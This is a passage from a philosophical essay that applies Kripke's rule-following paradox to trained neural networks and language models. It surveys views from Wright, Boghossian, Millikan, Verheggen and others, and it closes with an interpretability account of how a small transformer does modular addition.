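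It is also unclear whether the girl detects that 10 fits, or whether 10 fits because she takes it to. If she detects it, something other than her attitude makes 10 the right continuation, and the sceptic will ask what that is. If 10 fits because she takes it to, whatever seems right to her is right, as it was for the man with the sensation diary. Ginsborg accepts that explanation has to stop somewhere, and she would stop at the basic human inclination to take some ways of going on as appropriate. Her view describes well what the girl does that the parrot doesn't, but it does not meet the extensionality condition.

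### Wright's best judgments

Crispin Wright thinks that Kripke's own challenge has a fairly simple answer. In Boghossian's presentation of this answer in *Blind Rule-Following* (2012), people form general intentions, which cover cases they have never thought about. The woman intended to use "+" for addition, so her intention already covers 68 + 57.

Wright is puzzled by how a person can know what she intends without inferring it, when intentions have no distinctive feel and her later behaviour can show that she was wrong. Boghossian gives the example of Doron, who says he wants to play chess. We believe him even though he hasn't just run through all the rules in his head. But if he turns out at the board not to understand the rules, we conclude that he didn't have quite the intention he claimed.

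Wright answers that a person's best judgment about what she intends helps to determine what she intends. Her judgment is then more like a chairman's ruling that a meeting is over than a guest's guess that it is. If meaning works the same way, that would explain why the woman is normally right about what she means by "+".

Just as the chairman needs authority for his ruling, the woman's judgment has to qualify as "best". Wright can't define the best judgment as the one that gets her meaning right, because the judgment is supposed to settle what she means. We could require her to be sober, attentive and sincere, which other people can check without knowing what she means. But she must also understand the question "Do you mean addition?", which requires her to have the concept of addition already.

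Another option is to accept her judgment unless there is some reason to doubt it, as there was with Doron. If she confidently answered 5 to 68 + 57, that would be such a reason. But her answer counts against her judgment only if the judgment was about addition. And if she meets only small sums, no such reason will arise.

Boghossian objects that a judgment needs a content before it can determine anything. If the woman judges that she means addition, something has to make this a judgment about addition rather than quaddition. If a further judgment does so, we can ask the same question about that one. If something else does, a theory of content should have explained that instead. Boghossian doesn't regard the objection as decisive. But Wright takes the notion of judgment as primitive, so his proposal explains a speaker's authority better than it explains how her thoughts come to have content.

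### Meaning as a state of its own kind

A non-reductionist accepts that nobody can explain meaning in terms that don't already involve meaning or understanding. On the simplest version of this view, the woman's meaning addition is a distinct kind of state, not a feeling, a disposition or any other kind of state. It rules out her meaning quus because it is the state of meaning addition.

Kripke calls this proposal desperate because it leaves the state completely mysterious and doesn't explain how someone can be confident that she is in it. He also sees a logical difficulty in the idea that any finite state in a finite mind could rule out a quus-like interpretation.

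Colin McGinn objected in 1984 that the sceptic assumes, without saying so, that talk of meaning can't be irreducible, and that Kripke never defends this assumption. McGinn also points out that Kripke was happy to take meaning for granted in *Naming and Necessity*. According to the encyclopedia, McGinn seems to overlook Kripke's short discussion of the proposal that meaning is irreducible. Boghossian argued in 1989 that Kripke would have to show that irreducible facts about meaning are inherently strange, and that he doesn't. He adds in *Blind Rule-Following* that consciousness has also resisted scientific explanation. Few people conclude from this that nobody is conscious, so calling irreducible meaning mysterious is a weaker criticism than it sounds.

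Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, takes up the logical difficulty. She argues that a finite mind doesn't have to contain infinitely many answers. It only has to be able to carry out a process that leads to the right answer in each new case. This removes the puzzle about size, but the sceptic can still ask which process the mind is carrying out. Lawson notes that for Kripke even an infinite addition table in the mind would not settle the question, since someone could read it in a non-standard way.

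John McDowell rejects the assumption behind this last point. He thinks the sceptic treats everything in a person's mind like a signpost, which has to be interpreted before it points anywhere. If that were true, each interpretation would need a further interpretation, and nothing would ever mean anything. McDowell concludes that understanding doesn't always involve interpretation. When someone asks the woman for 68 + 57 in her own language, she hears a question about a sum, without first hearing a noise and choosing a meaning for it.

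McDowell is probably right about how this seems to the woman. But the encyclopedia, discussing a similar diagnosis by Barry Stroud, points out that the extensionality condition alone raises the sceptic's question again. Even if she interprets nothing, something should account for her understanding "+" as plus. McDowell would answer that this demand is part of the confusion. People who accept irreducible facts about meaning will probably accept that answer, but others will feel that he has refused to discuss the problem.

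Boghossian holds that the contents of thoughts, but not the meanings of words, are basic. This lets him avoid a circle. If following a rule requires an intention, and that intention consists of mental symbols that get their meaning from further rules, no one can ever begin to follow a rule. He denies that people follow rules for their mental symbols, since they have no access to such symbols and may not even have any.

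### The regress of inference

Boghossian also argues that even a mind that already has contentful intentions would have trouble following a rule. Suppose someone intends to answer every email as soon as it arrives. When a message appears, to act on her intention she has to think that this is an email she has just received, and infer that she should answer it now. But to infer is itself to follow a rule, roughly: from "If C, do A" and "C", conclude "do A". If she follows that rule by having an intention as well, she needs another inference to apply it, and so on without end.

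Boghossian sets out the problem as five claims that can't all be true:

1. It is possible to follow rules.
2. Following a rule consists in acting on one's acceptance of it.
3. Accepting a rule consists in being in a state with a general content, such as an intention.
4. Acting on such a state in particular circumstances involves inferring what it calls for.
5. Inference involves following a rule.

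Boghossian thinks the third claim is the natural one to give up. In that case, people must follow their most basic rules "blindly", as Wittgenstein put it, without consulting any representation of what the rules require. Dispositions would fit this description, since a fragile glass breaks without inferring that it should. But they bring back the finitude and error problems. Boghossian adds that accepting a rule is supposed to explain why someone is disposed to conform to it, and since nothing explains itself, the acceptance can't be the disposition. This leaves him with the idea that acting on a general rule is basic too and involves no inference, which amounts to rejecting the fourth claim. He admits it is not obvious whether this makes sense.

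Wright (2012) traces his version of the problem to conversations with Boghossian about Lewis Carroll. On his "modus ponens model", someone follows a rule if we can explain her act by citing the rule and the fact that the circumstances call for it, and if we can describe those circumstances without relying on the rule. The model works for rules about emails, but not for the rule of calling blue things "blue". To apply that rule to a postbox, a speaker must already have judged that the postbox is blue, so she needs the concept before she can follow the rule for the word. Wright concludes that in basic cases like this one we aren't really guided by anything.

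### Miller's answer

Miller tries to answer Boghossian, Wright and Kripke together in *Wittgenstein and the Possibility of Meaning* (2024). According to the encyclopedia, he thinks that to understand "+" is to intend to use it in accordance with the relevant standard. He treats it as a basic fact about a speaker that her intention concerns addition and not quaddition. She needs no second rule to get from accepting the rule for addition to answering 125, because training in a practice has enabled her to apply the rule directly. Miller adds that general facts about human nature all but guarantee that this training succeeds.

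In his review of the book, Boghossian (2025) first attributes to Kripke a model of rule-following in which a person must accept the rule, and her acceptance must both explain what she does and make it rational from her point of view. Miller's proposal is least convincing on rationality. Reiland discusses an earlier version of the proposal, in which training and custom sustain a causal transition from the intention and the email to the reply. He finds it unsatisfactory because the person takes the intention and the email to support her conclusion, which looks like inference.

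Reiland would prefer to deny that inference always requires following a rule. Someone can infer from the rain that the street will be wet without consulting a rule of logic. This seems the least demanding way to stop the regress, but it doesn't exclude quus. Miller excludes quus by treating the content of the speaker's intention as basic. He also appeals to training, but this doesn't reduce what we have to accept as basic, because he describes training and practice in terms that already involve meaning.

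### What these views require of a network

Non-reductionists hold that a network adds if it is in a state of meaning addition, and that no list of physical features amounts to being in that state. On this view, an engineer could know every weight and still not know whether the network adds. Miller's version makes the human case easier than the network's, because the facts of human nature that support our training need not hold for a machine. The Llama model that added 15-digit numbers but failed at 16 digits shows that training can succeed on the examples without teaching the model to continue as intended.

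Wright's proposal requires judgments. A language model can output the sentence "By '+' I mean addition", but on his view the sentence matters only if it expresses a judgment, and a judgment needs a content of its own.

Boghossian allows that a calculator adds, in the sense that its programming has "internalized" the rule and explains its answers. The calculator has no reasons for its answers, but he thinks only a person's rule-following requires them. He warns, though, that moving from a person's intentions to the states of a mechanism doesn't remove the regress. If the mechanism stores the rule as an explicit instruction, it needs some way of working out what the instruction requires in each case. Qwen3-32B had the rule for column addition in its prompt and still wrote the wrong digit in most steps. If the weights produce the answer without consulting an instruction, there is no regress,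 but the account of rule-following then relies on dispositions again.

Ginsborg's requirement is the easiest to turn into a design. Suppose an engineer gives an adding network a second output, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a proposed answer fits the earlier sums in the prompt, all of which involve numbers below 57.

| Problem | Proposed answer | Fit score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 0.98 |
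| 19 + 19 | 28 | 0.95 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 0.30 |
| 68 + 57 | 5 | 0.91 |

The engineer will say that the score is wrong about 28, and wrong both times about 68 + 57. These errors alone don't rule out counting the score as the network's taking an answer to be appropriate, because people also do this with wrong answers. But the score, like the signal for green, can't be the standard that makes it wrong. That standard has to come from somewhere else, and Ginsborg's own candidate, the network's dispositions, has the error problem.

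Leaving the standard aside, the score should at least depend on earlier uses and affect what the network does if it is to play the role of the attitude. The engineer could test the first condition by adding 60 + 3 = 5 and 80 + 9 = 5 to the prompt and checking whether the scores for 68 + 57 change. If the scores never change, whatever the earlier sums are, they don't measure fit with past use. As for the second condition, a low score that makes the network try again would resemble the pupil crossing out her 28, but a score that is only logged would not.

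Even if the score passes both tests, it might be an estimate of how well an answer fits or of how likely the engineer is to approve of it. Training doesn't distinguish between the two if, in all the training examples, she approves of exactly the answers that fit. Later tests could separate them, but couldn't rule out every other quantity that the score might be tracking. Haddock's question about correct and quorrect therefore applies to the score as well. Ginsborg replies in the girl's case that taking something to be correct is basic. The engineer could say the same about her network, but no one could tell from its weights or scores whether she was right.

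## Training history, shared practice and later decisions

Most of the candidates so far have been features of the woman, or of the network, at the moment of answering. But what a thing is often depends on facts outside it. A banknote is genuine because a central bank issued it, so a forger's copy is counterfeit even if it is physically identical. Similarly, what the woman means by "+" might depend on how she came to use it, on the people she uses it with, or even on what those people decide later.

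### The hoverfly's purpose

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, agrees with Kripke that a disposition can't be its own standard, but she thinks that a purpose set by history can supply one. To mean addition by "+" is to have the purpose of following the rule for addition, and to answer 5 to "68 + 57" is to fail in that purpose. A person's purposes can't all come from putting them into words or images, since these would need interpreting in turn. There must therefore be some purposes that nobody represents, and Millikan takes these to be biological, like the heart's purpose of pumping blood. Hearts also thump, but only the pumping is their purpose, because only the pumping done by earlier hearts helps explain why hearts exist today.

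Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He doesn't fly straight at a female, but turns so that their paths will cross. Females are all about the same size and cruise at about 8 metres per second, so he can steer by the moving spot on his retina alone:

turn = angle of the image − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

For an image 60 degrees off centre that moves at 100 degrees per second, the formula gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so the male hoverfly turns through 130 degrees. Hoverflies presumably don't work through the formula, but according to the biologists Collett and Land, males conform to it even when the passing object is a dried pea or a block of wood.

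Suppose that, by chance, no female has ever crossed a male hoverfly's view at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Every successful chase then also fits the "quoverfly" rule, which is the same as the original except that the male does nothing at those speeds. Millikan says the male's purpose is still to follow the original rule, because conforming to that rule explains how his ancestors caught females. The exception adds nothing to this explanation, just as the color of Millikan's red, fur-lined coat adds nothing to the explanation of why it keeps her warm.

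She then changes the example so that the flies' dispositions fit the rival too. In the new version, every normal male has a blind spot for these speeds and so does nothing. His purpose is the same as before, because doing nothing at these speeds never helped an ancestor to reproduce. He therefore fails to fulfil his purpose when he does nothing, even though no hoverfly has ever done better.

This answers the error problem much better than dispositionalists can. A blind hoverfly still has the purpose, even though it lacks the disposition. When a hoverfly chases a pebble, it is acting on its disposition, but it won't achieve what the chase is for. The purpose also doesn't depend on a good success rate. Sperm have tails so that they can reach an egg, though very few do.

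Nobody inherits a rule for "+", so Millikan has to show that a creature can learn new purposes. She uses the example of rats, which inherit a rule of avoiding the taste of anything they ate shortly before falling ill. When a rat falls ill after eating soap, this rule and the rat's own experience give it the purpose of avoiding what tastes like soap. It has this purpose even if no rat has ever eaten soap before, and even if the soap was harmless and an infection caused the illness. Millikan thinks that humans learn in a similar way, through much more general mechanisms. These mechanisms, together with lessons in arithmetic, give the woman the purpose of adding.

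Millikan leaves it to psychologists to say what the mechanisms are. This is reasonable for a philosopher, but the sceptic wants to know why lessons with numbers below 57 should produce the purpose of adding rather than quadding. She answers people who ask how she knows that we don't all mean quus by saying that if we did, "plus" would mean quus, and "we all mean plus" would still be true. That deals with a question about knowledge, but it doesn't tell us which function we mean.

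Millikan also admits that her case against the quoverfly rule assumes a real difference between natural properties and grue-like ones. Without that assumption, the original rule could just as well be the one with the extra clause, as plus is when defined in terms of quus and plum. History therefore can't exclude the quoverfly rule without something like Lewis's naturalness. Her use of naturalness is perhaps easier to accept than his, because she needs it only to say which explanations are good ones, and biologists need that anyway.

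### What a network's training is for

Training shapes a network's weights somewhat as evolution shaped the hoverfly. It repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the error, so they have their current values because of how they performed on the training examples. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning and design, like evolution, can give an internal state a function if the state reliably helps guide successful behaviour.

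If so, an adding network may have the purpose of adding. On Millikan's view, the Llama model that failed at 16-digit numbers could have the purpose of adding them but lack the ability, like the hoverfly with a blind spot.

It is less clear that the purpose is addition. Suppose a typing error in the engineer's training file gives 43 as the answer to 23 + 19. A network that outputs 42 for this sum will score worse than one that outputs 43. Training therefore pushes the network towards a wrong answer if its purpose is to add, but towards the right one if its purpose is to match the file. In a file without errors, both purposes fit every example.

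Jerry Fodor made a similar point against biological theories in 1990. A frog snaps at flies, but also at any other small dark thing that moves. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all such things were flies, so "fly" and "small dark moving thing" both describe what the ancestors successfully snapped at. Millikan can answer that the ancestors survived because they swallowed food, and only flies were food. A similar defence of addition is harder to give for the network, because its weights changed according to whether its outputs matched the file. Addition enters the explanation only indirectly, through the engineer, who added to make the file and will discard a network that can't add.

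We could let the engineer's purpose determine the network's. Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes her purpose about plus rather than some other function, and Millikan would trace it to the evolution of human learning. This doesn't lead to a regress, but it means that the network's standard comes from a person.

In other cases the training signal distinguishes between purposes that fit the same data. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that had learned to play the video game CoinRun in levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Running right and reaching the coin had gone together in training, but the reward came from reaching the coin, and running right only helped the agent get there. On a purpose-based view the agent failed, and most people would agree.

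Language models are a harder case because their training has several stages. Developers first train them to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, then to follow instructions, and then to produce answers that people rate highly. If many of the people who wrote the text believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, prediction will sometimes favour "Sydney", while the later stages favour "Canberra". The last stage determined the final weights, so a theorist could give it priority, but it made small changes to abilities that came from the first. Animals can have conflicting purposes too. Millikan's rat may acquire the purpose of avoiding corn when it will starve unless it eats corn. Millikan doesn't have to choose one purpose for the rat, but someone who wants to know whether a model's output is correct has to choose one for the model.

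### A duplicate without a history

The standard test for views of this kind is a thought experiment that Donald Davidson described in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks exactly as the man would, but he has no past.

A Swampwoman who duplicates our adder would say 125 when asked for 68 + 57. On Millikan's view she has no purposes, at least at first, so she means nothing by "+" and saying 5 would not have been a mistake. Many people find this very hard to believe, since she could take over the adder's job as an accountant without anyone noticing. Defenders of the view can compare her to a banknote assembled by lightning, which would not be genuine even though it would buy just as much as a real note until someone found out where it came from.

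Shea's response, which Landau and Keren recommend for artificial systems, lies in between. He accepts that a new Swampman's states have no settled content, but holds that they begin to acquire it once Swampman interacts with his surroundings, learns from the results and settles into ways of succeeding. This makes the verdict less shocking, because Swampwoman might mean addition by the end of her first week at work. But it leaves open how much success is enough, and the sums she does in a week are consistent with many quus-like functions.

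An engineer copies a trained network because it works, so the copy continues the original's history, much as a hoverfly continues its parents'. A Swampman network would instead be a file of random numbers that happens to match the trained file exactly. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, the chance of such a match is about 1 in 10^4,800,000. Two such files would produce the same activations and outputs for every input. If only the trained network has the purpose of adding, then only it can make mistakes in addition, and examining the weights or activations would not show which network that is.

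Solving the error problem by appeal to history means accepting that internal states alone don't fix how a concept applies. Anyone who finds that absurd needs another solution.

### Kripke's sceptical solution

Kripke's Wittgenstein agrees with the sceptic that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means addition. He then asks when other people are entitled to say that she does, and why it is useful to say so.

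A teacher says that a pupil has learned to add once she has given the answers the teacher would give to enough small sums and has stopped making bizarre mistakes. Shopkeepers will then trust her to work out her change. If she later answers 5 to 68 + 57 and sticks to it, people will stop saying that she means addition. According to Kripke, we say that she means addition as long as she gives answers like 125, and we usually get this backwards by supposing that she will say 125 because she means addition.

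On this account, someone considered entirely apart from other people can't be said to follow a rule correctly or incorrectly, because the only standard is what seems right to him. But Kripke allows us to say that someone who lives alone, such as Robinson Crusoe, follows rules if he passes the tests we apply to one another.

It is easy to take this as a theory on which the correct answer is whatever most people would say. Kripke rejects that theory because it is dispositionalism again, applied to a group, and it has the same finitude and error problems. Millikan's comparison with the game of jackstraws, in which players pick up straws without disturbing the others, shows why agreement doesn't prevent error. Someone who keeps moving the other straws needs a steadier hand, and it won't help her to agree more closely with everyone about the rules. Similarly, someone who speaks falsely may know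 the language perfectly well. (McDowell also gives shared practice a central place, but he doesn't try to describe it without mentioning meaning.)

In 1989 Boghossian argued that the sceptical solution is incoherent. On the usual reading, it says that sentences like "she means addition by '+'" have a use but don't state facts. But whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means, so if there are no facts about meaning, there are no facts about what it would take for any sentence to be true. Yet the defender of the sceptical solution claims to know one such fact, that sentences about meaning have no conditions under which they are true. In *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007), Hattiangadi argued that every sceptical solution is incoherent and concluded that there must be facts about what people mean.

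The best reply relies on George Wilson's distinction between denying the kind of fact the sceptic demanded and denying that anyone means anything. Someone can say that "it is true that she means addition" adds nothing to "she means addition", and that in this undemanding sense there are facts about meaning. This seems to avoid the contradiction, but the sceptical solution then describes when we call someone an adder and no longer explains what makes 125 the right answer for her to give. Even if Boghossian and Hattiangadi are right, their argument doesn't explain this either. It shows that the sceptic has gone wrong somewhere, but doesn't identify which of the candidates he rejected was the right one.

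People already treat networks much as the teacher treats the pupil. They give a network some sums, compare its outputs with an answer key (which Barman and colleagues describe as a set of frozen judgments), and say that it can add if it does well. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that only people do the judging in such exchanges. They decide whether a language model's output is correct and take responsibility for using it, while the model makes no commitments that others could hold it to. Fenoglio holds that "no fact about an isolated system determines normative status", so greater ability would not change a model's status, though future institutions might.

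This depends on the plausible premise that only a participant in mutual criticism can have commitments. But an output can be wrong without being a broken commitment. A thermometer that reads 30 degrees in a snowstorm is wrong, though nobody expects it to justify its reading. People may be able to judge whether the answer 5 is a mistake without the system being able to criticize them in return, although the standard then belongs to the people who judge.

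### Conforming and communicating

Claudine Verheggen argues that to mean anything by her words, a speaker must have communicated with other people, but need not use words as they do. People who say that meaning is social often confuse this with the claim that a speaker must use words as her community does. Suppose a woman calls every vehicle with an engine a "car", including buses and tractors. Her neighbour soon works this out, and they understand each other. If her community's usage fixed what she meant, she would be wrong whenever she called a tractor a "car". On Verheggen's view, she can mean something different by the word than other people do and still be right.

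Verheggen builds on Davidson's idea of triangulation. When a child and her father both react to a cat, and to each other's reactions, their reactions converge on the cat. This gives a reason to say that the child is responding to the cat and not to an image on her retina. If her father says "no" when she calls a fox a cat, she also has some reason to distinguish what seems right to her from what is right. But their reactions converge on many properties, since the cat is also an animal and a cat-before-2100. Verheggen accepts that the two people must already be able to think about what they share, so triangulation doesn't explain meaning in terms of anything simpler.

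Her distinction matters for language models because they conform to human usage on an enormous scale, but most of their training involves no communication. A user can correct a model during a conversation, and the correction may affect its next answer. But the model's weights stay the same, so the correction is usually lost when the conversation ends unless someone stores it or uses it in later training. On the first view, the model's conformity might be enough for it to mean what we mean, but on Verheggen's view it is not enough.

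### Whether language models inherit our words

If meaning can come from history and from other people, a language model may get the meanings of its words from the people who wrote its training text. Koch argues for this in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots*, at least for names and for a larger class of words he calls paradigm terms. He starts from Kripke's earlier work on names, which holds that a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to whoever was first given it. Koch imagines Martha, who first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. Everything she believes about Obama is false, but she is still talking about him when she repeats it.

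Kripke thought that a speaker who picks up a name joins the chain only by intending to use it as others did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor when he calls the aardvark. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but he argues that the intention matters only because it ensures that a speaker goes on using the name as others did. He thinks a language model's design also ensures this, because developers build the model to use words as they occur in the text it learned from. His argument depends on the premise that any mechanism with this effect is enough.

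Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject that premise. They describe a woman, Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people judge that she has said something false, even though her sentence would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat, so her intention seems to decide what the word means here. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that every word needs such an intention, since any string of sounds could belong to infinitely many languages. The intention can be unconscious. It is enough that a thought about the animal leads Sita to speak.

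Their argument also requires that language models lack even these modest intentions. One reason they give is that a model assigns "bat" the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true of the code that enters the model, but later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. This difference isn't an intention, but it removes one reason for denying that the model has one. Their other main reason is that developers train models to predict tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token. This assumes that the training objective settles what a model's states are for, and the case of the misprinted sum showed how hard that can be to establish.

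Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on the community's writing would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that outputs don't depend on meaning. Koch could accept the example but conclude that the two models' words refer to different things because the words came from different people. On either interpretation, the weights don't determine what the words mean. The example works less well for models that learn from pictures. If speakers of English* call dogs "cats", their captions will not match ours.

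Koch's view is attractive if we extend it from names to "+". A model that outputs "68 + 57 = 5" has then produced a false sentence about addition, whether or not it can add, just as Martha said something false about Obama. But this doesn't answer the sceptic, because the model's "+" means whatever "+" meant in its training text, and the sceptic hasn't agreed that it meant anything definite. We also can't use the view to predict how the model will apply "+", since being part of the chain didn't give Martha any true beliefs about Obama.

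In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg (2025) ask whether mathematicians could ever trust a language model's proofs as they trust one another's. Their concern is how the model will use a symbol in future cases, and they leave aside what makes a use correct. Even a model with a perfect record might have picked up a deviant concept. For example, it might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it gives 5.

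One objection is that a human colleague might do the same. Tanswell and Berg reply that people have similar biology and a shared culture, and that long experience shows such deviance to be rare among people and easy to correct. Their argument assumes that language models have nothing comparable. That seems reasonable for biology, but models could build up a record of rare and correctable deviance over time. Tanswell and Berg say that their conclusion would stand however reliable models became, but then their argument depends entirely on similar biology, which is only indirect evidence of how anyone will treat a new case and didn't prevent the pupil who never carries from writing 28.

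Mathematicians can also check a proof with software such as Lean, which applies fixed rules to each step. Tanswell and Berg object that a language model may make mistakes when translating the proof into Lean's notation. That risk is real when the model also translates the statement of the theorem. But if a mathematician writes that statement in Lean herself, a deviant concept on line 1,389 will normally make the check fail.

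### Cases that nobody has settled yet

So far we have asked what makes the answer to a new case correct, but some cases may have no correct answer. Until 2005, people learned the word "planet" from nine examples. In July of that year astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, an icy body beyond Pluto that they believed was larger than Pluto, and NASA called it the tenth planet. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto. It is hard to find anything in people's heads or in their practice in 2005 that already excluded Eris from the planets, so it is hard to say that NASA had been wrong.

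Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher who had worked closely with Wittgenstein, introduced the term "open texture" for this feature of concepts in 1945. He asked what we should say of a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Our use of "cat" doesn't settle whether such a creature is a cat. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People regularly hesitate over how to apply a vague word like "heap", whereas "cat" and "gold" cause little trouble in ordinary use, even though no definition of them covers every situation that might arise.

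Waismann thought that mathematical concepts were different, since a definition of "triangle" can be complete. So open texture doesn't make 68 + 57 an open question. The sceptic also goes much further than Waismann did in claiming that nothing settles any new case, whereas open texture makes sense only if ordinary cats are clearly cats.

In 1982 the philosopher Mark Wilson described an isolated people who have never seen an aeroplane. One lands near them, and they call it a great silver bird, feeling that they are using "bird" just as they always have. But if they had first found the same plane wrecked in the jungle, they would have called it a great silver house, and that would have felt just as natural. Wilson used the case to argue that a word is not attached to a definite property from the start, and that its extension becomes settled over time, partly through accidents such as which case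 comes up first.

Some philosophers, including Henry Jackman, say that later use can help fix what earlier speakers meant. On this view, NASA was wrong in 2005 because of a vote in 2006. This fits the way people talk about past mistakes. But it makes what someone means today depend on events she can't know about, and it lets a foolish decision make her wrong. It seems simpler to say that the vote settled an open question. On either view, decisions can't answer the sceptic about plus, because he can reinterpret the words that express them.

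When a concept has to be extended, there may be several good ways to do it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment who calls the task "concept extrapolation", gives temperature as an example of a concept with more than one successor. In a simple gas, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the particles. Physicists also define it by how the entropy S, a measure of the number of possible microscopic arrangements, changes with the energy E:

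1/T = ∂S/∂E

For an ordinary gas the two definitions agree. They come apart for a set of atomic spins, each of which has either a low energy or one that is higher by an amount ε. If N is the number of spins and n of them are in the higher state, the second definition gives

1/T = (k/ε) ln((N − n)/n)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. With a quarter of the spins in the higher state, the logarithm is ln 3, or about 1.1. With three quarters, it is about −1.1, and the temperature is negative. The first definition gives no answer, because a spin's energy isn't kinetic. Physicists have produced such states in the laboratory since 1951, and most of them accept negative temperatures. Jörn Dunkel and Stefan Hilbert argued in 2014 for another definition of entropy, on which temperature is never negative, and other physicists disputed this. Someone who learned "temperature" from kettles and weather reports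 had not already taken a side.

Reflection can help people choose between successors. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI alignment, sees extending concepts to unfamiliar cases as an important part of philosophy, and wants AI systems to do it in ways that people would endorse on reflection. But his "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021) gives a reason to doubt that reflection always leads to one answer. It considers the idea that a person should value whatever she would value after ideal reflection. There are many reasonable ways to reflect, they may lead her to different values, and nothing further determines which is right, so at some point she has to choose. The same seems true of concepts. Two careful physicists could start with the same kettle and end with different definitions of temperature without either making a mistake.

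A network produces an output even for a case that people haven't settled. That output is neither right nor wrong, although an answer key may mark it as one or the other. Armstrong wants a system to notice when its examples support several extensions that disagree about a new case, and to find out which one people want before acting on any of them. This would have been a sensible way to handle the moved coin in CoinRun. This approach works only for extensions the system has constructed, and no system can construct every quus-like rival.

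## Identifying the algorithm inside a trained network

An observer could look for the rule in a network's internal workings instead of judging the network by its answers. Kripke discussed this idea for machines in general on pages 32 to 35 of his book. Someone might reply to the sceptic by pointing to an adding machine and saying that by "+" she meant the function this machine computes.

If the "machine" is a program on paper, the sceptic can reinterpret its instructions, just as he reinterpreted "count". If it is a physical object, it is finite, so it runs out of room for digits, and it can break down. Imagine an old adding machine in which a lever carries the 1 from the units column to the tens. The lever has worked loose, so the machine gives 28 for 19 + 19. We call it faulty because its maker built it to add. But another maker might have fitted a loose lever on purpose, to show children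 what goes wrong when they forget to carry. For him 28 is the right result, even though the two machines could be physically identical. Kripke concludes that what counts as a breakdown depends on the program the maker intended the machine to run. The account therefore relies on someone's intentions, which the machine was supposed to explain.

Edward Stabler replied in 1987 that the standard account of physical computation needs only a small addition to escape this circle. Roughly, a machine computes addition if it would give the sum for any numbers, provided it kept working normally for long enough. Jeff Buechner, defending Kripke in 2011, objected that nobody can say what "working normally" is without first saying which function the machine computes. Stabler seems right that an engineer can describe many faults, such as a melted wire, without mentioning addition. But she can't call the wire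 damaged just because it melted, since a fuse also works by melting.

With a trained network, it is easier to tell whether the computer has malfunctioned but harder to tell whether the model has. Engineers wrote the software that multiplies activations by weights, and they have the file of weights. If a stray particle flips a bit in memory, the computer has departed from that file and has clearly malfunctioned. But when Llama-3.2-1B got its 16-digit sums wrong, the hardware did exactly what the software and the file required. Whether the model broke down as an adder depends on whether it was running an algorithm for addition, and nobody wrote one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. An engineer's intention may therefore determine which function the model was meant to compute, but it can't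 determine the steps for computing it.

The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* describes a language model as always following one very complicated rule, which is to turn its input into numbers and multiply them by huge matrices. The remaining task is to find out when this rule reduces, for certain inputs, to a simple one. Teachers ask pupils to show their work for a similar reason, but a model's written steps are weak evidence of which rule it followed, because they are only more output. The post instead proposes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activations how it produces its output.

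### Adding around a circle

The classic success in this field is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), though it is now mainly of historical interest because the network was tiny. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind most language models. It did modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. This network used the numbers from 0 to 112, so the correct answer to 68 + 57 was 12, the remainder when 125 is divided by 113.

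There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of such numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right while failing on the others, which suggests that it had memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. (Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement "grokking".)

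The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. For a frequency k, it places the number n on a circle at an angle of

360° × kn ÷ 113

and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. As n goes from 0 to 113, each of these traces a wave with k complete cycles. With k = 14, and leaving out whole turns, 68 is at 152.9° and 57 is at 22.3°. Call these angles A and B. The network combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

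cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

This gives it the cosine and sine of 175.2°, which is where 12 lies on the same circle. To choose an answer, it scores every candidate, using the candidate's own angle C:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

The score is 1 if the candidate is correct and lower otherwise. But one circle isn't enough to clearly separate the candidates, because 20 lies only 3.2° from the correct answer, 12, and scores 0.998. The network therefore used five frequencies and added the scores. The table shows three candidates for 68 + 57, assuming for simplicity that all five frequencies count equally.

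| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
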